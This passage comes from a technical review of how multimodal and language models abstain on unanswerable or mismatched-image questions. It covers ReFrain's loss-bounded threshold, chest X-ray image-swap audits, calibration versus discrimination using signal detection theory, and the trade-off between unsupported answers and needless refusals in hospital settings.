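All these methods set a threshold first and measure afterwards how many correct answers are lost on matching images. ReFrain, the method in Zhang (2026), *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, starts instead with a limit on how many correct answers the system may lose, then abstains as often as that limit allows. It suits a company that has already adapted a model to its task and doesn't want an update to break answers that users rely on.

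ReFrain trains a linear probe on the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its reply. The probe produces a number $s(x)$ that is high when the question looks answerable. Using separate calibration questions, the developer then picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that keeps the losses within the limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{\text{correct answers with } s(x) < \tau}{\text{all answerable questions}} \le \varepsilon$$

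If a new question scores below $\tau$, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above"; otherwise the answer stands. It can't turn a right answer into a different wrong one, but it can't correct a mistake either.

Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer questions, then added abstention to the fine-tuned model in several ways. The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable multiple-choice questions of the three types in the steering table.

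| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Old errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, nothing added | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, limit 0% | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| The same probe at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP (extra signals from CLIP, plus training) | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

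The third and fourth rows use the same probe on the same model and differ only in the threshold. Changing the threshold raises abstention by 18 points but loses 290 correct answers. CLIP-UP shows why Zhang counts individual losses. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points because the 41 corrected errors offset most of the 62 lost answers, but anyone who relied on those 62 answers would have noticed the loss.

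The count of losses leaves out some false abstentions. If the model misread an answerable image and the system replaced its wrong answer with an abstention, Zhang records no loss. That makes sense for protecting existing behaviour, but the user still receives a refusal for an answerable image.

The limit applies to the calibration questions and may not hold exactly on others. With a limit of 1%, the loss on the test was 1.24%. For a limit of zero, Zhang proves that if a new group of related images comes from the same source as the 183 calibration groups, the chance that it contains any lost answers is at most 1 in 184.

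Zhang then froze the whole system and tested it on school science diagrams that had not been used to develop it. With the 0.5% limit, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 21.7% to 66.1%, and the model kept all 836 of its correct answers. Ordinary training reached 71.0% but lost four correct answers. ReFrain was less effective on diagrams that did not match their question, declining only 33.7% of them, compared with 42.4% for CLIP-UP and 49.4% for ordinary training. Most of its advantage over CLIP-UP came from questions with missing or unrelated options.

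### Training on a single problem

A text-only result suggests that very little training can be enough to make a model abstain when it already notices the problem. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used a single arithmetic question, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but omits the initial rate. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model, told to abstain if the question is unanswerable. For ten updates, they trained the model to match the teacher's word choices without being given that instruction.

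After training on the payphone question with its rate missing, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while false abstention rose from 0.0% to 3.2%. The instruction alone raised abstention to 74.8%, and training on 1,120 mixed problems raised it to 76.7%. The gain disappeared when Li and Gu trained the model on the payphone question with the rate restored. It also depended on the choice of problem, as two others brought almost no improvement. Nobody has tried this method with mismatched images, and it would probably fail where the model does not detect the mismatch.

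### Access, running cost and false abstention

| Method | Access to the model | Extra cost per request | Cost on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Weights, for training | None | 3.5–25.0% declined (Qwen2.5-VL-7B); 44.3% in one InternVL3-8B run |
| *Dr. No* | Internal activity, and a sparse autoencoder for that model | About 1% more time and 0.5 GiB of memory | Accuracy down 1.2 points (unrelated-image pairs) to 6 points (UNK-VQA) |
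| TC-LIA alone | None | About 0.17 seconds | About a third declined |
| ReFrain, limit 0.5% | Scores of all first tokens | Almost none | 8 correct answers lost out of 5,626 questions |
| AbstentionOPSD (text only) | Weights, for training | None | 3.2% declined |

The last column mixes different measures and tests, so readers can't use it to rank the methods. ReFrain's tiny loss, for example, was measured on multiple-choice questions with a "none of the above" option, which makes declining easy to express. TIDE's tests also included free-form questions.

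The choice of method will often depend on access to the model. A hospital that uses a closed model through an ordinary interface can't train its weights or steer its activity, and usually can't see the scores of all possible first tokens, so it is left with a prompt or an outside detector. The detector adds little running time, since a full answer from the vision-language model took about 2.7 seconds in Miah and colleagues' tests, and rejecting an image saves that time. The bigger drawback is that the detector needlessly rejects some images.

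If an X-ray file carries a patient number, software can catch a scan from the wrong patient by comparing that number with the one on the request, without analyzing the image. A better picture detector may be the wrong tool for this error.

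## Whether willingness to abstain is separate from accuracy and calibration

Abstention needs a separate test only if more accurate or better calibrated models do not also decline more readily on the wrong image. Miyai and colleagues argue that their benchmark captures an aspect of trustworthiness that earlier ones missed, and Miah and colleagues call the detection of unsupported answers "an important AI safety requirement". Together these positions amount to three claims: accuracy does not show how readily a model abstains, calibration does not show it either, and how readily a model abstains matters for safety. Each claim needs its own test, because a habit, such as writing long sentences, can be independent of accuracy and still be harmless.

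### Accurate answers without the image

High accuracy on matching images is evidence of how a model handles wrong images only if the model needed the right image to answer correctly, and often it doesn't. Without images, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy overall. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range, so the text contributed more to their accuracy than the images did on all six benchmarks.

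Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that chose by benchmark score would have picked a model that can't take an X-ray as input and so can't detect that one belongs to the wrong patient.

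One remedy is to delete every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, which left about a quarter of the questions. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower score understates the model's ability to use images. The questions have at most five options, so random guessing should get at least 20% right, and a score below that suggests that the filter mostly left questions whose wording misleads the model. The filtered questions are a better test of vision, but they all have matching images, so they still don't measure what the model does with a mismatched image, such as a photograph of a dog.

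### Swapping one X-ray for another

A more direct way to test whether a model uses the image is to change the image and keep the question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the 1,852 questions that asked whether a finding was present, they substituted another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer, then one with the opposite answer. They also tried a photograph of a cat. The table shows how five of the systems did on the questions each had originally answered correctly.

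| System | Accuracy | Kept its answer, same-answer film | Kept its answer, opposite-answer film | Reply to the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 78% | 46% | Declined 86% of the questions, otherwise "No" |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74% | 52% | "No" whenever it answered |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76% | 47% | "No" whenever it answered |
| Vision-only classifier | 72.2% (finding questions only) | 82% | 41% | "Yes" to 84% |
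| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 100% | "Yes" |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question regardless of the image. Always answering "Yes" would score 100% on one part of the test, where every finding was present. The first four systems in the table used the image but left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the right answer was reversed.

The swap can't separate a misreading of the new film from an answer taken from the question, so these results don't show that these four ignore the picture half the time. The vision-only classifier receives no question text and still kept 41%, so it must have misread many of the new films. The vision-language models probably misread many too.

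The models' responses to a cat photograph are better evidence about abstention. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B differ by only four points in accuracy, but when shown the cat, Gemma usually replied that there was no chest in the picture, while Qwen always answered "No". Nobody could have predicted this difference from their scores on X-rays. However, Lotfinia and colleagues used the same cat photograph for every question, so the difference may not hold for unrelated images in general.

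### Ordinary scores and unsolvable questions

Across 22 models, Miyai and colleagues report correlations of 0.07 to 0.39 (1 would be perfect) between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on unsolvable questions. The lowest was for unrelated images under an ordinary prompt. CogVLM2-19B, an open model, answered 85.4% of the normal questions correctly, but it declined none of the questions it got right when they were paired with an unrelated image. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 73.9% of the normal questions correctly and handled both versions correctly 69.1% of the time.

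With only 22 models, though, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.39 runs from about zero to 0.7, so the link could still be fairly strong, though not near-perfect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many were small open models whose developers were competing on ordinary benchmarks. If developers now train for both skills, the correlation across current models could be higher without either skill causing the other.

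Changing abstention without changing ability would be stronger evidence that the two are separate than a correlation, and Luo and colleagues did this with four small open language models. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples and rewrote only the responses. The models declined more unanswerable questions when the new responses were abstentions and fewer when they were answers. Abstention changed a good deal, and the researchers report no loss of general capability. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions declined, so the gain could come from better detection of those questions or from a lower threshold for declining.

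### Where accuracy does help

Accuracy and abstention are somewhat related. When Miah and colleagues told models to classify the image first, most of the models that did this well were large or recent. But this pattern concerns how well models can tell images apart when prompted to, which is different from how readily they decline unprompted.

Stronger evidence comes from text. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models only to answer factual questions correctly, then used a separate confidence score to withhold the least certain answers. They compared each trained model with the version without this training at the same share of questions answered. Accuracy training lowered the error rate among the answers given in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 percentage points on average.

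That looks like abstention improving with accuracy, but the researchers split the error rate into two parts. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions, and $r_0$ was its error rate before any changes, then

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{r_0}{a} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-a}{a}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of unanswered questions that the model had originally got wrong.

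A system's error rate can improve even as it becomes worse at choosing which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the system withholds 20 answers, 15 of which are wrong. That leaves 25 errors in 80 answers, or 31%. If training then corrects eight answers but makes the confidence score worse, so that only 12 of the 20 withheld answers are wrong, the system makes 20 errors in 80 answers, or 25%.

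In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often weakened the models' own confidence signals, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe retrained on the new model mostly preserved the ability to pick out wrong answers. The experiment used only questions that have answers, so the result applies to declining when the model would answer incorrectly. It doesn't show whether accuracy training helps when no answer exists.

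### Calibration on one set of images

Calibration is measured on a particular set of inputs, so a model's calibration on matching X-rays doesn't show that it is calibrated on mismatched controls. Suppose a model reads 100 matching X-rays with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on average. A tester then adds 25 photographs of dogs, and the model reports a lung finding for each, again with 80% confidence. Now 80 of 125 answers are right, or 64%, so it is overconfident by 16 percentage points on the combined set.

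Experiments show this gap. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, cite a test of 40 medical models in which accuracy collapsed as the images got worse while confidence stayed high or rose. For their own study, they took cases that MedGemma, Google's medical model, had answered correctly and confidently on clear images, and degraded the input step by step. MedGemma could choose an "I don't know" option. Yet at the first step where its share of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always naming the most common class, it still answered between 16% and 100% of the cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of degradation.

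Low confidence didn't reliably produce abstention either. On clear photographs of skin lesions, two other models, Ovis and LLaVA-Med, spread their probability over several options in every case, yet neither ever abstained. On photographs of the retina, Ovis abstained every time. Hao and Floresca set a low bar for uncertainty, counting even a 90% to 10% split between two options. The letter for abstaining also differed between the datasets, so Ovis may have favoured one letter. Still, a doctor would judge Ovis either extremely cautious or reckless depending on which dataset's results they saw.

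In the X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues found another weakness in the confidence signal. They blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding, which changed some of the systems' correct answers but not others. The systems had been no more confident in the answers that depended on that region than in those that did not.

### The cost of declining

Even a perfectly calibrated model needs a rule for when to answer. In Chow's rule an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

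$$1-p \le c, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge 1-c.$$

Suppose two hospitals use the same calibrated model. In one, a radiologist reads every declined film within minutes, so the hospital sets the penalty for declining, $c$, at 0.05 and requires 95% confidence. The other has no radiologist at night, so it sets $c$ at 0.3 and requires 70%. When the model is 85% confident about a film, the first system declines and the second answers, and both follow the rule correctly. Calibration makes the 85% usable, but the decision also depends on $c$.

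A prompt can apparently change how much weight a model gives to the harm of a wrong answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a warning that any wrong answer could have extreme consequences, including prison for the person who built the system, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 41.7% of the unanswerable university-level questions, up from 1.2%. Its accuracy on the answerable ones fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. The warning also gives explicit permission to decline, so the threatened consequences may account for only part of the change.

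Changing the reward for abstaining during training may have little effect on how often a model answers. The training method TruthRL gives a language model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen reward for abstaining. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, an ideal model should answer when its confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues trained all three versions, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. They interpret this as training producing much the same policy whatever the reward, but few questions may instead have had confidence levels between 25% and 75%, where the reward would make a difference.

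### Confidence scores that bunch together

Chow's rule is useful only if confidence varies with the evidence. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated every answer rated at or below a cut-off as an abstention. The table adds the false abstention rate, which can be calculated from their other figures.

| Treated as abstention | University questions: unanswerable declined | University questions: answerable declined | Long documents: unanswerable declined | Long documents: answerable declined |
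|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 1 | 6% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Confidence 1–2 | 14% | 3% | 43% | 3% |
| Confidence 1–3 | 27% | 8% | 53% | 6% |
| Confidence 1–4 | 59% | 34% | 77% | 19% |

On the university questions, which depend on pictures, Claude gave its top rating to 41% of the questions that had no answer. Any cut-off strict enough to make Claude decline those questions would make it decline every other question too. The ratings worked better on long documents, where a missing page is easier to notice.

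The researchers call the ratings on the university questions a weak signal, which is fair, though the table shows that they had some value. The results of the warning prompt count more against them. By the same arithmetic, the prompt made Claude decline about 5% of the answerable university questions and 42% of the unanswerable ones, which is better than the cut-off at 3 did on either group. The model could evidently use information about the evidence that its ratings did not reflect.

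For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Madhusudhan and colleagues used the model's own probabilities to decide when to abstain. The best threshold they found, 0.98 or 0.99, made the system abstain on every question. Their scoring formula contributed to this result. It gives random abstention a negative score, and they recorded a zero for always abstaining, so a useless signal would always score best by abstaining on every question. But they also found that the probabilities ranked the answers about as well as chance.

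Agreement between a model's repeated answers reveals little about whether the image supports them, because a model can invent the same finding every time. Miah and colleagues measured semantic entropy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by sampling many answers and checking how much their meanings differed. This measure separated matching images from real but unrelated ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. The model's own labels, when the prompt requested them, reached 0.76 on in-domain controls and 0.84 on out-of-domain ones.

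### Calibration with a "none of these" option

A defender of calibration could object that all these tests use the wrong set of inputs. If the set included controls, and "none of these" were a possible outcome, a calibrated model would give that outcome a high probability for the dog. It would then abstain under Chow's rule, leaving no separate property to measure.

The objection is right that better probabilities would solve much of the problem, but calibration alone would not be enough, even over this larger set. A model also needs discrimination, which is the ability to tell images that match the task from those that don't. In a four-image test with three controls, a model that gives "none of these" a probability of 75% for every image is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell an X-ray from a dog.

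The right probabilities also depend on how common controls are, as does abstention precision, which dropped from 96% in a four-image test to 8% in a hospital where 1% of images are wrong. A model that learned its probabilities on the test would greatly overestimate the chance that an image in the hospital is wrong. Correcting this requires knowing how often people send the wrong image, which few hospitals will have measured.

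Even if the probabilities are right for the hospital, someone still has to choose $c$. So the objection shows that abstention is related to some kind of calibration, but not to calibration as researchers normally measure it, on matching images.

### Discrimination and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes the two remaining parts, discrimination and willingness. Assume that each image produces a mismatch signal inside the model. The signal follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of image, but its average is 0 for matching images and higher for mismatched controls. The model declines whenever the signal exceeds a threshold.

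| Average signal for controls | Threshold | Controls declined | Matching images declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |

If the controls average 2, raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 cuts abstention on them from 84% to 31%, although the model detects mismatches just as well as before. If they average 1, the model is much worse at detecting mismatches, but it still abstains on 84% of controls with a threshold of 0. So we can't tell from the abstention rate on controls whether a model is good at detecting mismatches or just quick to abstain.

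Overall accuracy can't separate a model's willingness to abstain from its ability to tell matching images from mismatched ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges building damage, notes that when a test contains many unsafe buildings, a model can become more accurate by calling buildings unsafe more readily, without getting better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. The same happens in a four-image test. With the controls' average at 2, a threshold of 1 gives the right decision on 84% of all images. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises this to 86%, even though the model then refuses half the matching images.

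A tester can work backwards from the two rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the distance between the averages,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the abstention rate on controls, $F$ is the false abstention rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. On the scale used in the table, the threshold is $-z(F)$.

The results of Ahmed and colleagues for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit this picture fairly well, if every reply to a control that was not a mirage counts as an abstention. With no added instruction, $d'$ was 2.3 and the threshold was 2.1. The threshold fell to 0.3 when the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, and to −0.6 when it told the model to check the image first, with $d'$ at about 1.8 in both cases. The prompts made the model far more willing to decline but no better at telling the images apart. These figures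 are rough because blank frames and other patients' X-rays can't really share one normal curve.

Newer models show the same split. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling these tasks from the others, with $d'$ rising from 1.37 to 1.78, but it also leaned more towards acting. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 held back on about 66% of the tasks where it should have, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, and wrongly held back on 9% of the others, compared with 21%. Between two DeepSeek models, $d'$ hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while correct abstentions fell from about 56% to 46%. Judged only by correct abstentions, both developers' newer models look worse, even though GPT-5.5 had become better at telling the tasks apart.

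A model's threshold depends on the prompt, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models whether texts were written by AI and varied what the prompt said about how common AI texts were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". Reversing the order of the answer options moved it by 0.78 on average, while $d'$, which measures discrimination, changed by only 0.16. The paper concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and prompt together. Willingness to abstain is separate from discrimination in this sense, but a single number for a model's willingness would mean little without the prompt.

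### Whether it matters for safety

The argument for treating abstention as a safety matter is that failures can go unnoticed. Asadi and colleagues give the example of an image that fails to upload or gets lost between two programs in an automated system. The model describes an image anyway, and its reply looks just like a normal reading. Another program may copy the finding into a report, and a doctor may act on it. In their test with missing images, the invented diagnoses often included heart attacks and melanoma, which could send a patient for urgent treatment. An invented normal result could be worse, because it gives nobody a reason to check again.

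The harm this does depends on what happens next. If a radiologist opens the file before signing the report, they will see the dog, and the error wastes only a few seconds. If the finding goes straight into a database, it may stay there. The surrounding system can also catch the error. Asadi and colleagues cite their own companion study of heart-imaging models, in which a controlling program compared each model's replies with its output when the image was missing or the question was changed. The combined system produced no mirages and lost no accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages. A hospital can therefore safely use a model that rarely abstains if something else checks its output.

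False abstention does harm too. In the hospital example, 1% of 10,000 requests have the wrong image. If the model has a $d'$ of 2 and the threshold is 2.5, it answers 69 of the 100 mismatched requests and needlessly declines about 60 of the others. With the threshold at 1, it answers only 16 mismatched requests but needlessly declines about 1,570 others. The lower threshold prevents 53 unsupported answers but adds roughly 1,510 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer is at least 28 times as harmful as a needless refusal. That seems likely when a refusal means checking an attachment, but doubtful when it delays the reading of an emergency scan overnight.

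Safety depends on whether the abstention threshold suits the setting where the model is used and whether the model discriminates well enough for at least one threshold to be acceptable. A model that is more willing to abstain is therefore not automatically safer.

Published safety scores mostly measure something other than willingness to abstain on mismatched images. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, weighting refusals more heavily. The harms include cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. Counting harmless requests prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first, just as including matching images does in a test of abstention. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026)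 applies the same $d'$ formula to refusals of harmful requests.

But these are policy refusals, which depend on what the user wants, not on what the image shows. The question "Is there consolidation in the left lung?" is harmless with any image, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to decline when the image is of a dog.
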